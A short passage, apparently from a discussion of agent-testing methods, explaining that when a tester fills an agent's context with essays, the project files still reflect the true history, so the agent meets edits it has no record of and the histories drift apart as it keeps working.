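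An agent's files also pose a difficulty because they contain the results of the true history, whatever is in the context. An agent whose context is filled with essays will therefore find edits in the project that it has no record of making. If the tester lets it keep working, its own actions will be added to the context, and after enough steps the histories will differ in length and in more than the original fill.
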